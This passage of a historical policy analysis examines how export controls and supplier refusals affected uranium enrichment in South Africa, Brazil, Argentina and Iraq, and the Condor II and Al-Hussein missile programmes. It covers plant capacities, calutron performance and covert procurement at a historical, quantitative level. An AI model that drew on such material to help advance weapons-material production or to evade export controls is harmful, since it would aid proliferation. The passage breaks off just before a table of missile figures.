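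Cochran (1994), in *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons*, dates the last American fuel shipment to November 1975, four years after South Africa started building its pilot enrichment plant. Kelley (2020), who went to South Africa in 1993 as an IAEA inspector, recalls in *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme* that his hosts said broken American agreements had pushed their country to innovate. The dates don't support that claim, at least for enrichment. The loss of American fuel did force the operators of the Safari-1 reactor to run it at 5 megawatts instead of 20, which slowed their research until South Africa could make its own fuel, in about 1981.

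According to Kelley, South Africa's engineers developed their unusual enrichment process at home to stay clear of international controls. The centrifuge had been secret since 1960, and South Africa had no partner willing to share it. In the South African process, uranium gas and a great deal of hydrogen spin at high speed inside a small fixed tube. Kelley calls it so inefficient that no other country considered using it again. It was also dangerous, and the pilot plant had seven tall stacks for burning off hydrogen in an emergency.

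The process was less home-grown than South African officials later suggested. A. J. A. Roux, the head of the country's Atomic Energy Board, acknowledged in 1976 that early American assistance, especially the training of his scientists, had been indispensable. France sold small quantities of uranium hexafluoride gas without requiring inspections, and instruments and valves arrived by indirect routes. But some parts never came. According to the institute's report, these included the seals where a spinning shaft enters a compressor, which the engineers eventually had to develop on their own.

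### What the pilot plant produced

The first stages of the pilot plant, known as the Y-Plant, ran at the end of 1974. Cochran dates the first run of the whole plant to March 1977 and the first highly enriched uranium to January 1978. The weapon designers had built a bomb without its uranium core by mid-1977, then had to wait about one and a half to two and a half years for enough enriched uranium to make one. They had it by the end of 1978 on Cochran's dates, or in the second half of 1979 on the institute's, and it was only about 80 percent uranium-235.

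In August 1979 the plant broke down. Cochran attributes this to a chemical reaction between the uranium gas and the hydrogen. According to Kelley, the plant had worked well on high-quality French gas, but in 1979 the operators switched to gas made in South Africa, and impurities soon plugged the tiny holes in the tubes. The plant did not produce highly enriched uranium again until July 1981. If Kelley is right, the switch to poorer gas stopped production for nearly two years, a larger loss than any that can be attributed to the American fuel stop.

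The loss had little effect on the arsenal. In about 1982 a test exposed a serious safety defect in the bomb's mechanical design, and South Africa completed no devices between then and 1988. Enriched uranium piled up in storage while the engineers redesigned the bomb.

The Institute for Science and International Security reports that the Y-Plant had a design capacity of 10,000 to 15,000 SWU a year, and that later improvements raised this to a potential 20,000, which the plant never reached. Cochran, working from the waste that the plant left behind, estimated a lifetime total of about 149,000 SWU, or some 11,500 a year from March 1977 to the plant's closure in February 1990. The institute's *Highly Enriched Uranium Inventories in South Africa* (2015) gives a total of about 990 kg of highly enriched uranium, with an average enrichment of 68 percent. At the average waste concentration that South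 Africa published, producing this much would have taken about 118,000 SWU, or roughly 9,000 a year.

About 478 kg went to the weapons programme, and seven bomb cores contained 385 kg of it at the end.

South Africa's process used 10,000 kWh per SWU, according to the World Nuclear Association, so an output of 10,000 SWU a year would take 100 million kWh. A modern centrifuge plant would need about half a million. Even so, 100 million kWh a year is a steady load of only 11 megawatts, which an industrial country can easily supply. The institute estimates that 10,000 SWU could yield about 60 kg of weapons-grade uranium, roughly enough for one South African bomb a year. A very inefficient process can therefore be adequate for a government that wants only seven bombs.

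### The commercial plant

The same waste was a serious problem for reactor fuel. South Africa had planned a large export plant, and in the mid-1970s it announced that it would soon sell enriched uranium at a third of the American price. It needed foreign money, so Roux and his colleagues courted the French atomic energy commission and STEAG, a West German energy company willing to take a 20 percent stake. Neither the French nor the West German government gave the necessary approval.

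*Into the Cold War* puts the planned capacity of the second plant, the Z-Plant, at 5 million SWU a year. Cochran, interpreting the tonnage that Roux had announced, thought 2 million was more likely. A lack of foreign capital reduced the plant to 300,000. Even then it had 56 modules with about 500,000 separating elements in each, or 28 million in all. Each element produced about a hundredth of an SWU a year, compared with five SWU for the least productive early-1980s centrifuges that Krass describes.

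At full output, and at the same rate of power use, the Z-Plant would have drawn about 340 megawatts. It was meant to fuel two reactors at Koeberg, near Cape Town, with a combined capacity of 1,844 megawatts, so it would have used nearly a fifth of the electricity generated from its fuel. The reactors started up in 1984 and 1985, but the plant delivered its first fuel-grade uranium only in August 1988, and South Africa had to buy 260 tonnes from Belgium and Switzerland in the meantime. According to Kelley, South Africa never exported any uranium enriched by the process.

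South Africa's choice of process affected output per machine more than any other term in the formula for the time to a goal, and the Y-Plant compensated for the lower output by using more tubes and more power. Being refused foreign capital reduced the number of machines South Africa could install in the Z-Plant.

The effect on development time is harder to judge. South Africa's government decided to build the pilot plant in early 1969 and had its first highly enriched uranium nine years later. Pakistan, working from stolen designs but with a weaker industry, took about eight years from authorising its laboratory to making weapons-grade material. The comparison is rough, and it understates South Africa's development time because several years of laboratory work preceded the 1969 decision. Still, it suggests that South Africa took only somewhat longer to develop its own less efficient process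 than Pakistan took to copy a better one.

### Brazil and the jet nozzle

Brazil had been trying to get centrifuges since 1954. In the early 1970s it asked the United States for enrichment technology, without success, and in 1974 the United States stopped signing new contracts to supply enriched uranium to anyone. Brazil had just bought an American power reactor, Angra I, that needed this fuel. According to a CIA report quoted by Cleary, Brazil then chose West Germany as its main supplier "primarily because Bonn was willing to provide a uranium enrichment plant".

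Brazil's 1975 agreement with West Germany covered two to eight reactors, worth $2 billion to $8 billion, along with enrichment and reprocessing. Brazil wanted its enrichment plant to use centrifuges. West Germany could not transfer these without the consent of its partners in Urenco, and according to *Brazilian Navy Nuclear Program*, an encyclopedia article, the Netherlands vetoed the transfer. Some Brazilians suspected the Americans were behind the veto. West Germany instead offered the jet nozzle, an aerodynamic process that had worked only in the laboratory.

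The nozzle's developers Becker, Nogueira Batista and Völcker (1981) wrote in *Uranium Enrichment by the Separation Nozzle Method* that the process now used about as much energy as the American diffusion plants and would make economic sense in smaller, cheaper plants. That would have been much less energy than South Africa's process used, though still far more than the centrifuge needed. But no one had yet run the nozzle equipment commercially. Six years after the agreement, Brazil was still building its first cascade, which had 24 stages, far too few to make reactor fuel.

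The Carnegie Endowment (2004) found that after 15 years Brazil had little to show for its nuclear deal with Germany except an unfinished reactor and an unsuccessful enrichment programme.

By the late 1970s Brazil's military rulers had lost patience. *Brazil's Nuclear Ambitions, Past and Present* (Morrison) describes a secret parallel programme in which each service tried its own route to fissile material. The air force worked on lasers, the army on graphite reactors and the navy, from 1979, on centrifuges to make submarine fuel. None of this work was inspected. The German agreement required safeguards on any Brazilian plant that used know-how from the deal, which was probably another reason to keep the navy's work separate.

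The navy's team built its first centrifuge in 1981 and had nine by 1984. In September 1987 the navy announced that it could enrich uranium, though it had reportedly made only a few kilograms of uranium enriched to 1.2 percent, not far above the natural level. A pilot plant opened the next year. Foreign supplies still mattered. One researcher whom Morrison cites says the navy delayed the announcement so it could first smuggle in key machinery, including a West German precision lathe.

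Brazil lost development time, and it never had a nozzle plant that worked well enough to be worth enlarging. If the navy had begun in 1975 instead of 1979 and taken just as long, its pilot plant would have opened in 1984, so trying the nozzle process first delayed Brazil by roughly four years. This assumes that Brazil would have started its own project at once if West Germany had offered nothing. If the Dutch had agreed to the sale, Brazil might have had working centrifuges even sooner, but with inspectors in the plant.

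### Argentina's diffusion plant

Argentina's enrichment programme is the worst documented of the three. *Parallel Power Play* (Dunlap, 2017), a history of nuclear technology in Argentina and Brazil, reports that a few senior diplomats still controlled access to the sensitive files in the Argentine foreign ministry's archive.

American sanctions began in 1978, when Congress made inspection of all a buyer's nuclear plants a condition of supply, which Argentina would not accept. The loss of American fuel threatened Argentina's research reactors, which needed enriched uranium, and its promising new business of selling such reactors to other developing countries. Its electricity supply was not threatened, because its power reactors ran on natural uranium.

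Argentine engineers built the plant at Pilcaniyeu, a remote site in Patagonia. They chose gaseous diffusion, probably because it had the longest record of any process and did not need the fast centrifuge rotors that suppliers guarded most closely. In November 1983, weeks before the military handed power to an elected government, Argentina announced that it could enrich uranium.

Argentina mastered the process quickly, within about five years of the American refusal, but the plant produced little afterwards. In the formula's terms, the problems came after development, in the number of stages Argentina could build and keep running and in the yield of each stage. Diffusion suits small producers badly, because a small plant would probably use more power for the same output than the very large plants from which the usual figures come.

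The refusal alone probably did not cause the project. Dunlap writes that by the 1970s both countries had a lasting state policy of "technological autonomy", meaning self-sufficiency at every stage from mining to reprocessing. Argentina might have tried enrichment anyway, though perhaps later and more openly.

| | South Africa (Y-Plant) | Brazil (jet nozzle) | Argentina |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | US reactor fuel, 1975 | US enrichment technology and new fuel contracts, by 1974; Urenco centrifuges, about 1975 | US nuclear supplies, 1978 |
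| Start of the substitute | Pilot plant approved 1969 | Agreement with West Germany, 1975 | Secret project of the late 1970s |
| Result | First highly enriched uranium in 1978; 9,000 to 11,500 SWU a year | No plant of commercial size | Success announced in 1983; little output |
| Main loss | Output per machine | Development time | Number of machines and output of each |

### Was it money and politics?

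Slow progress in these countries had causes besides denial. Cleary attributes the failure of the German–Brazilian deal partly to rising costs, a shortage of money, doubts about whether Brazil needed so much power, and the poor performance of the nozzle. The military government had badly overestimated the growth in demand for electricity. Angra I did not enter commercial service until 1984 and the German reactors were unfinished, so Brazil needed hardly any fuel and had no pressing reason to rescue the enrichment plant.

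In 1974, STEAG and the South Africans compared the jet nozzle with the vortex tube and found little difference between them. Yet the vortex tube went on to supply South Africa's nuclear arsenal, while Brazil's work on the jet nozzle came to nothing. The physics can't explain much of that gap. According to the institute, South Africa succeeded because the Y-Plant was vital to the bomb project, so the government kept funding it through years of trial and error. South Africa also needed much less uranium, enough for one bomb a year, while Brazil wanted to fuel a fleet of power stations.

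Money explains less about why Brazil was working on the nozzle process. Brazil had asked for a centrifuge plant, but the Dutch refused, so it spent the project's funds and several years of work on an unproven process. With more money or determination, Brazil might have made the nozzle work, as South Africa did with its own process, but it would still have paid many times more for electricity than a country with centrifuges.

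The military side of these programmes also ended because of politics, not a shortage of technology. South Africa closed the Y-Plant in 1990 and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, with apartheid collapsing and the war in Angola over. Brazil and Argentina, both by then under elected governments, agreed the same year to inspect each other's nuclear plants and to let the IAEA inspect them too.

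Brazil kept its centrifuges, and in 2006 it opened a plant at Resende with machines that the navy had designed. Morrison reports that the plant cost $180 million and would save $10 million to $12 million a year on imported fuel. At that rate, the savings would take at least 15 years to cover the construction cost, not counting running costs, and Brazil could already buy the fuel abroad when the plant opened.

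## Iraq: electromagnetic separation, 1981 to 1991

Iraq chose an even less efficient enrichment process than South Africa, Brazil or Argentina had. From 1982 it developed calutrons, the electromagnetic machines that the United States had abandoned in the 1940s. By January 1991, when allied bombing in the Gulf War stopped the programme, Iraq had made about 1.3 kg of slightly enriched uranium and only a few grams of highly enriched uranium.

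UN inspectors exposed the programme in June 1991, when they photographed a convoy of trucks taking machine parts out of a military compound. *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (Davis and Kay, 1992) is an early account by two of the inspectors of what they had found. Albright, who also took part in the inspections, later studied Iraq's monthly progress reports and concluded in *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (1997) that the machines had run much worse than inspectors first believed.

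### The choice of an abandoned process

In the second half of 1981 Iraqi scientists compared methods of enriching uranium. According to Albright, they ranked electromagnetic separation first and gaseous diffusion second, and thought the centrifuge too difficult. The United States had declassified much of the technology of the calutron, the machine used for electromagnetic separation, after the Second World War, so Iraq could start from published American work. Calutrons are large and have few moving parts, which suited inexperienced engineers better than a centrifuge spinning at tens of thousands of revolutions a minute. They also work independently, so one can break down without stopping the others.

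The scientists also ranked the calutron higher because no control list covered its main equipment or the software for designing it. The relevant machine tools were also uncontrolled, according to *EMIS Procurement* (2003), on the website Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks. The lack of controls mattered because Iraq could not at first make most of the equipment itself.

The scientists knew that the process would need long development, a lot of money and a large workforce, and that it would waste uranium. It also used a lot of power, but this worried Iraq less than it would have worried most countries, because electricity was cheap there and, as Davis and Kay point out, much of the country's hydroelectric capacity was unused. Iraq's main calutron plant had a 175-megawatt substation, though the site would not have drawn that much all the time. A modern centrifuge plant could make 15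 kg of weapons-grade uranium a year, Iraq's goal for the calutron plant, on a steady load of under 20 kilowatts. This estimate uses rates given by the World Nuclear Association and assumes that 0.25 percent uranium-235 is left in the waste.

Jafar Dhia Jafar, the physicist who led the programme, recommended the calutron. In the 1970s he had worked at Imperial College London and at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, on experiments with large magnets and beams of charged particles, both of which a calutron requires. Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks gives this training as part of the reason for his advice. A mechanical engineer might well have ranked the processes differently.

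Iraq worked on gaseous diffusion at the same time, mainly to supply slightly enriched uranium for the calutrons. The effect of export controls is easier to see here. Iraqi officials told inspectors that they gave up diffusion partly because they doubted they could buy what it needed without attracting attention abroad. But the work had also gone badly in the laboratory. Albright reports that the only type of barrier the team got to work was one specialists usually consider too fragile for an industrial plant. Iraq cut back the project in 1987 and cancelled it in 1989.

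### The bombing of Osirak and the visit to CERN

Like Pakistan, Iraq had begun with plutonium. It first asked France for a gas-graphite reactor, a type that could have produced enough plutonium for five to eight bombs a year (Reiter 2005, *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*). France refused, but in 1975 it agreed to sell Iraq a research reactor, Osirak, that was much less suited to making plutonium. Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak on 7 June 1981, before it started up.

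Iraq tried to buy a replacement reactor but had realised by 1985 that it could not, according to the Arms Control Association. The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion, concluded in *Nuclear* that the raid and the failure to replace the reactor "compelled" Iraq to pursue enrichment in secret. Jafar told inspectors that the enrichment programme could not have gone ahead without the raid.

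The Swiss physicist Andre Gsponer argues that Iraq's interest in calutrons began before the raid, contrary to the usual view. In *The origin of Iraq's nuclear weapons program*, Erkman, Gsponer and colleagues (2008) describe how an Iraqi engineer came to CERN in the spring of 1979, on Jafar's instructions, and asked for construction details of an unusually large magnet. The engineer said he was interested in storing energy, but that would have needed a superconducting magnet, and this one was not superconducting. Gsponer, who worked on the experiment that used the magnet, concluded that Iraq wanted to build calutrons. He left CERN and, in a 1980 paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, warned about electromagnetic separation and mentioned Iraq.

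This is an inference from one conversation. The physicist who met the engineer thought the visit unremarkable because everything he told the engineer was in published papers. Iraq also eventually chose a different kind of magnet. But Gsponer wrote down his suspicion a year before the raid, so it was not hindsight. Evidence from Iraq gives it some support. According to Albright, Iraqi documents and a former official, Khidhir Hamza, date the first work on calutron-related subjects to the 1970s. Former colleagues have called Hamza unreliable, but the documents are separate evidence.

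Iraq was probably interested in calutrons before the bombing, but did not formally decide to build an enrichment programme until late 1981. The raid also led to the return of Jafar, the person best able to lead such a programme. Reiter reports that he had been in prison since 1979 on suspicion of helping the opposition, and that Saddam Hussein recalled him to the nuclear programme in September 1981.

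Israel's bombing of the Osirak reactor in 1981, rather than export controls, turned Iraq from plutonium to uranium. Suppliers made the change permanent by refusing to sell Iraq another reactor. Export controls had more influence on which enrichment process Iraq chose, because they made diffusion equipment hard to buy and kept the best centrifuge designs secret. Jafar's experience then made the calutron look more manageable than it turned out to be.

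### Whether losing the reactor cost Iraq time

Reiter collects four estimates of how much plutonium Osirak could have made each year: about 1 kg from the CIA, 2 kg from the Iraqis, 4 kg from the French and 8 kg from the Israelis. If a bomb needed 5 kg, Reiter's minimum for a sophisticated design, Iraq would have taken five years on the CIA's figure and less than eight months on Israel's. On any of the four estimates, a reactor that started up in late 1981 could have made enough for one bomb before 1988, if nobody detected the work.

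Reiter thinks someone would have noticed if Iraq had diverted plutonium from the reactor. Diverting enough for one weapon would have required about 1,200 separate movements of radioactive uranium rods in and out of the reactor pool. French technicians worked at the site every day and had the right to be there until 1989. The extra production would also have used fuel faster than normal research did, and France supplied the fuel. He concludes that the French would have cut off supplies, so the raid destroyed a route that was already nearly useless for weapons.

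Reiter considers Jeremy Tamsett's argument the strongest on the other side. Tamsett argues that the raid forced Iraq into enrichment, where it met scientific and engineering problems it could not overcome, and that its failure to build a bomb by 1991 proves the point. Reiter replies that Tamsett estimates Osirak's output at 25 kg of plutonium a year, far above the other estimates. He adds that in 1991 Iraqi scientists still had not solved several weapon design problems that would also have delayed a plutonium bomb.

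Two years after the raid, the CIA's assessment, *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983), called it a significant setback that had probably not changed Iraq's long-range ambitions. Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), which drew on new Iraqi sources, found that the raid led Iraq to start a secret weapons programme but also pushed that programme onto a harder and slower technical route.

Reiter puts the nuclear programme at 400 scientists and $400 million before Israel's 1981 raid on Osirak, and at 7,000 scientists and $10 billion after it. Switching to enrichment delayed Iraq by years only if it could have cheated at Osirak for a long time under French supervision, which seems unlikely. A more interesting loss may have come in the mid-1970s, when France declined to sell Iraq the gas-graphite reactor. That refusal left Iraq with a reactor so poor at making plutonium that people still argue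 about whether bombing it mattered.

### Why a calutron makes so little

A calutron's magnetic field bends the path of each charged atom into an arc whose radius grows with the square root of the atom's mass. Uranium-238 is about 1.3 percent heavier than uranium-235, so the radius of its arc is only about 0.6 percent larger, and the two isotopes reach the collectors slightly apart.

One pass through an electromagnetic separator can enrich uranium far more than one stage of a diffusion plant can, but the separator processes little uranium because it has to carry every atom across as part of an electric current. A beam of 150 milliamps (mA), the strength Iraq was aiming for, moves about 32 grams of uranium a day, of which only 0.23 grams is uranium-235. Increasing the current helps only up to a point, because the charged atoms repel one another and the beams spread until the isotopes mix again.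 The separator also works in batches, so workers must keep stopping it to remove the uranium from the collectors and clean the inside.

The first-stage separators at Tarmiya, Iraq's main plant, were to have four beams each and to collect uranium 55 percent of the time. Each separator would collect about half a gram of uranium-235 a day, and 70 of them would collect roughly 12 kg a year. Each needed a magnet weighing more than 50 tons.

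### Planned and actual performance at Tarmiya

Iraqi engineers first separated uranium in January 1986, at the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad, after about four years of work on calutrons. A Yugoslav state company built the Tarmiya plant, north of Baghdad, and Iraqi workers used the same plans to build a second plant at Ash Sharqat, which never received any separators. Davis and Kay give Tarmiya's estimated cost as $2 billion to $3 billion. Albright's figures are hard to reconcile with that estimate. He puts the Yugoslav contract at about $110 million, with another $55 million for chemical buildings and power supply, and the cost of all five enrichment methods at more than $1 billion.

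Davis and Kay's figures show how far Tarmiya was from its design when the bombing started. "Availability" here means the share of time a separator spends collecting uranium.

| | Design or plan | January 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| First-stage separators | 70 | 8 running, 17 in assembly |
| Beam current | 150 mA | nearly 100 mA in one separator |
| Availability | 55 percent | 15–25 percent in the same separator |
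| Product | 15–30 kg a year at more than 90 percent uranium-235 | about 600 g in all, averaging 4 percent |

If all eight machines ran as well as that one, at 20 percent availability, the plant's share of its design capacity was:

(8 ÷ 70) × (100 ÷ 150) × (20 ÷ 55) ≈ 0.03

or about 3 percent. Workers had been installing roughly one separator a month. At that rate the other 62 would have taken just over five years, until early 1996.

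Even 3 percent was probably too high. Albright found that inspectors had misunderstood the Iraqis' term "availability" as the share of time a separator ran at its design output. The Iraqis meant the share of a run during which the machine collected anything, excluding the time between runs. In November 1990, the best month on record, the eight separators produced about 150 grams of uranium enriched to 4 percent. Albright calculated that this was about 5 percent of what those eight machines should have made. It was about 0.6 percent of what the whole plant of 70 should have made.

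Tarmiya's first year might be a poor guide to its future because new machines often run badly, so the prototypes at Tuwaitha are a better guide. Three of them were in their third year of operation in 1990, but Albright estimates that they still reached their design currents only about 15 percent of the time. Short circuits and breakdowns ended many runs early. In one good month, 12 of 26 runs failed before the machines began to collect any uranium.

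Together the two sites made roughly 1,300 grams of enriched uranium, which contained about 75 grams of uranium-235. Iraq wanted an initial 15 kg of weapons-grade uranium, which would have contained nearly 14 kg of uranium-235. The Tuwaitha team produced a few grams of HEU in 1989, but doing so cut output to almost nothing. Hamza said that this was a trick to quiet the critics of Jafar's programme, and the records fit his explanation, since the team made HEU only in that period.

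### How long a bomb's worth would have taken

The inspectors Davis and Kay estimated in their article that Iraq was 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb. A rough calculation gives a similar range, but only if every separator worked as designed from its first day. At its design output of 15 to 30 kg a year, the full plant would make 15 kg in 6 to 12 months, which amounts to 420 to 840 months of work by a single separator. Starting with eight separators and adding one a month, Iraq would have reached that total in about 22 to 34 months.

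If the separators had all run like the 100 mA machine, at about a quarter of their design output, the same 15 kg would have taken between four and six and a half years. Both calculations also assume that the second stage, which was to enrich Tarmiya's first product to weapons grade, would have been ready in time. Iraq planned 20 separators for this stage and had installed none.

Albright thought it highly unlikely that Iraq could have produced its first 15 kg from natural uranium before mid-1993, and expected the machines' problems to add at least a year or two. The Washington Institute's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapons Program* (1998) gives a similar date, the mid-1990s, for a small arsenal if Iraq had not invaded Kuwait. In March 1991, before the inspections began, Albright and Hibbs reported in *Hyping the Iraqi bomb* (1991) that credible estimates for producing weapons-grade uranium ran from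 five to ten years. The estimators did not know about the calutrons, but their estimates were at least as close to the plant's real performance as those of the inspectors who had seen it.

Estimates of Tarmiya's yearly output differ for much the same reason. An Iraqi planning study of 1987 expected 12.7 kg of weapons-grade uranium a year from natural uranium. Most inspectors in 1991 estimated 12 to 15 kg, though a few believed the plant could exceed 20 kg. Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks gives 10 to 15 kg. Albright attributes the higher figures to the assumption that the separators would collect uranium almost all the time, whereas Iraq was struggling to reach 55 percent. He thought that without better machines the plant might have made only a few kilograms a year.

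Iraq could have made up some of this by feeding the separators with slightly enriched uranium. Feed at 2.5 percent contains about three and a half times as much uranium-235 as natural uranium, so the same beam delivers proportionally more. According to the 1987 study, 1.7 tonnes of such feed would yield the first 15 kg after 24 months instead of 40. Iraq had bought almost exactly that amount from Italy, but it was under IAEA inspection and Iraq never diverted it. Around the end of 1989 Iraq asked Brazil for about five tonnes of uninspected material, and Brazil refused. By the study's calculation, doing without enriched feed added 16 months, but in practice the separators were running too badly for such feed to help much.

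### Soft iron

Tarmiya's magnets needed about 10,000 tonnes of soft iron, a very pure iron that is easy to magnetise. *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks* counts this requirement among the programme's biggest problems. A foreign contractor built Iraq a foundry in 1988, but the contract did not cover the know-how for making iron to the standard calutrons require, and the foundry made no suitable iron until June 1990. Under the original schedule, workers were due to be installing the second group of separators by then.

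To fill the gap, Iraq bought more than 5,600 tonnes of iron from six companies in Europe, of which 3,600 tonnes went to Tarmiya. The foundry had added about 2,000 tonnes by 1991, so the plant had a little over half of the iron it needed. This was more than enough for the 25 separators then running or being assembled. Because the foundry was finally working, iron shortages would probably have delayed the later stages less than they had delayed the first.

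This delay came from the switch to calutrons, which needed thousands of tonnes of magnet iron that a centrifuge plant would not. No government had restricted soft iron, so export controls did not directly cause the delay. Iraq had picked the calutron partly because its parts were easy to buy, but it needed some of them in quantities that few countries could make. It had similar, smaller problems with other parts, and settled for second-best graphite and copies of foreign power supplies.

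Iraq was also short of trained staff. It had first planned to install separators at Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat at the same time, so that one plant might survive if an enemy destroyed the other. In early 1990 it decided to finish Tarmiya first, because it could not train enough people for both sites. Albright points out that production would have stayed low until Iraq's engineers had made the ion sources and vacuum parts reliable, however many separators Iraq installed.

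### Centrifuges and the crash programme

By 1987 Mahdi Obeidi, who led the diffusion group, thought that Jafar's calutron programme was moving too slowly and might never solve its technical problems. That August his group left the atomic energy commission for its own site on the edge of Baghdad and began work on centrifuges, under the protection of Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamel. Iraq now had two enrichment teams whose leaders did not get on.

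Obeidi's engineers started with an American design from the 1930s and 1940s, which they found in the open literature. Machines built to it vibrated, leaked and used too much power. In August 1988 a German centrifuge expert brought secret drawings of much better machines to Baghdad. He and two colleagues later supplied components, advice and well over a hundred classified reports. By 1990 Iraq had a centrifuge working on a test stand. It planned to open a plant of 1,000 machines in 1994 to make 10 kg of weapons-grade uranium a year.

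Export controls had some effect even on this well-connected project. Iraq ordered parts for 50 test machines from European firms. Albright reports that tighter export rules kept it from getting all of them, but enough arrived for the research to continue. A German company also cancelled a second round of training courses in 1990, as the German government grew suspicious.

The centrifuge project gives a rough idea of how long the secrecy around that technology delayed Iraq. Its planners allowed seven years from starting work to opening a plant, and Pakistan, with stolen designs, had needed about eight to make weapons-grade uranium. If the German experts had come in 1981, Iraq might have opened a plant in 1988 and had its first 15 kg about 18 months later. Albright estimated that Tarmiya would not have delivered the same amount until 1994 or 1995, so the lack of good centrifuge designs may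 have set Iraq back by four or five years. That figure is probably too high, because the seven years were only a plan and Iraqi industry was weaker in 1981 than in 1987.

In mid-August 1990, two weeks after invading Kuwait, Iraq's leaders ordered scientists to build a nuclear weapon within six months. The scientists were to extract the HEU from the country's research reactor fuel rather than get it from its electromagnetic separators or centrifuges. France and the Soviet Union had supplied the reactors, and the IAEA was inspecting the fuel. Iraq planned to enrich some of the extracted HEU further in a small cascade of 50 centrifuges, which it had not yet built.

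By January 1991 this crash programme was several months late. Albright thought Iraq would probably not have finished a device before that summer or the end of the year, and a warhead small enough for a missile would have taken much longer. The crash programme was still by far Iraq's shortest route to a bomb. Nearly ten years of enrichment work had yielded less usable material than foreign suppliers had delivered as reactor fuel.

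### What analysts missed, and the new control lists

Davis and Kay call the failure to consider calutrons a major intelligence error, shared by government agencies, the IAEA and independent experts. Iraq had been able to buy the materials, machine tools and electronics for the process freely, as any research laboratory could. They say it is an open question whether the sheer quantities should have alerted someone. During the war, American planners thought Tarmiya might be a centrifuge plant or a missile factory. An aircraft diverted from another mission hit its largest building with a few rockets. The site became an important target only when later reconnaissance showed hundreds of people carrying equipment out.

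The United States had abandoned electromagnetic separation as wasteful because it had a better method, and Iraq did not. Analysts had assumed that nobody would put as much effort as Iraq did into a process the Americans had given up. Even after the first discoveries, some experts found it hard to believe that Iraq had relied on it so heavily. The CIA paper *Iraq* (2002) still called the process "antiquated" in the same sentence that named it as Iraq's most successful enrichment method.

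Davis and Kay also blame the experts for ignoring how modern electronics could improve an old machine. Iraq had added microprocessors, fibre optics and computer-aided manufacturing, which Davis and Kay believed had helped to keep the separators working more than half the time. The progress reports that Albright studied do not support this. Analysts were badly wrong about what Iraq would try, but much less wrong about how well it would work.

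The discovery led exporters to add the dual-use controls they had left out in the 1970s. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Why were the NSG Part 2 Guidelines created?* explains that one country, which it does not name, had put much of its secret weapons effort into buying unlisted dual-use goods and using them to build equipment that was on the group's list.

In April 1992 the group's 27 members met in Warsaw and agreed on a list of dual-use goods and rules for selling them. That July a British minister told Parliament that the members intended to bring the controls into effect by the end of the year (Hansard, 1992). The new list had some 65 items, according to VERTIC's *Export control over nuclear and other radioactive material*, and the group also clarified and updated its 1978 list of specifically nuclear goods. The new controls covered more of the goods Iraq had bought, but other countries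 could still read the American work from which Iraq had started.

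## Missiles built from older designs since the 1980s

Chatelus points out in *Limiting the Proliferation of WMD Means of Delivery* that no country has tried to build nuclear weapons without also working on ballistic missiles. A ballistic missile burns its fuel early in flight and then coasts to its target. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) covers rockets that can carry 500 kg at least 300 km, along with their stages and larger engines. Members are supposed to refuse most requests for these items, according to the Indian magazine Frontline.

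States that couldn't buy a modern missile often fell back on the Scud-B, a short-range Soviet missile that entered service in 1962 and descended from the German V-2 of the Second World War. Iraq, which owned hundreds, helped pay for a new missile, the Condor II, in the 1980s. When the war with Iran became urgent, it also rebuilt its Scuds to fly farther.

### The Condor II

Argentina's air force began developing a small missile, the Condor I, in 1979. In 1982 Argentina lost the Falklands War to Britain. France had imposed an arms embargo early in the fighting, which left Argentina with only five Exocet anti-ship missiles. The Nuclear Threat Initiative lists this embargo among the reasons Argentina wanted a much more capable missile of its own. That missile, the Condor II, was meant to carry 500 kg over 1,000 km, far enough to hit the Falklands from the mainland. Its solid fuel would be stored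 in the missile, ready for launch, whereas crews had to fill a Scud from tanker trucks.

Egypt and Iraq joined the project in the mid-1980s. Iraq promised just over three-quarters of the money, more than $3 billion, and Egypt acted as go-between. Argentina would develop the missile and then "pass the cookbook to Egypt and Iraq", an American official told the Wisconsin Project (*Egypt's Missile Efforts Succeed with Help from North Korea*). More than 150 West European engineers and 20 firms contributed.

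The project depended on companies in West Germany, Italy and France, whose governments joined the MTCR in 1987. The United States pressed those companies to withdraw, and in 1988 American prosecutors charged the Egyptian-born Abdelkader Helmy with conspiring to export missile materials. Egypt left the project the next year. The historian Owen Sirrs, whom NTI cites, thinks the Helmy case broke up the network.

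Iraq also stopped paying in 1989, but the reason is less clear. According to the Iraq Survey Group's report on missiles (CIA, 2004), Iraq cancelled because deliveries had fallen far behind schedule. NTI instead cites the cost of the Iran–Iraq War and a dip in oil prices. Suppliers pulling out could explain the late deliveries, but a 1988 test with a dummy had also revealed serious faults in the missile, and its guidance system never worked properly.

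That left Argentina to pay for the missile. The political scientist Dinshaw Mistry estimated that finishing the missile alone would have cost at least $6.6 billion, at a time when Argentine prices were rising 40 percent a month. In September 1989 American officials told President Carlos Menem that Argentina risked losing US credits if the work continued. The Federation of American Scientists cites a CIA report that Menem had formally ended the project by November 1990, against the air force's wishes. Argentina handed over the last "missing" parts in 1993 and wanted to buy sensitive American technology in return, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Argentina Abolishes Missile Program With Iraq* (1993).

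The Condor II never made a real flight. Stopping it was probably the MTCR's best result in these cases, though a customer's bankruptcy and a criminal prosecution helped a good deal. Argentina was also unusually vulnerable to Western pressure because it needed both Western parts and Western loans.

### Iraq stretches the Scud

The Soviet Union delivered 819 Scud-Bs to Iraq between 1974 and 1988. During the war that Iraq began with Iran in 1980, Iran could hit Baghdad with ordinary Scuds, but Iraq's Scuds could not reach Tehran, which was about twice their range from the border. The CIA's report says that Iraq tried and failed to buy longer-range missiles, and that this drove it to develop its own production.

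Iraqi engineers began studying a longer-range version of the Scud in late 1986. A test in August 1987 showed that the basic design worked, according to the Washington Institute's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction*. By early 1988 Iraq was firing the new missile, the Al-Hussein, at Tehran. The engineers used three Scuds to build each of the first missiles, but soon needed only one. In seven weeks the missiles killed about 2,000 Iranians, and more than a quarter of Tehran's ten million people fled.

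The US Department of Defense has published figures for both missiles, which are converted here to metric units:

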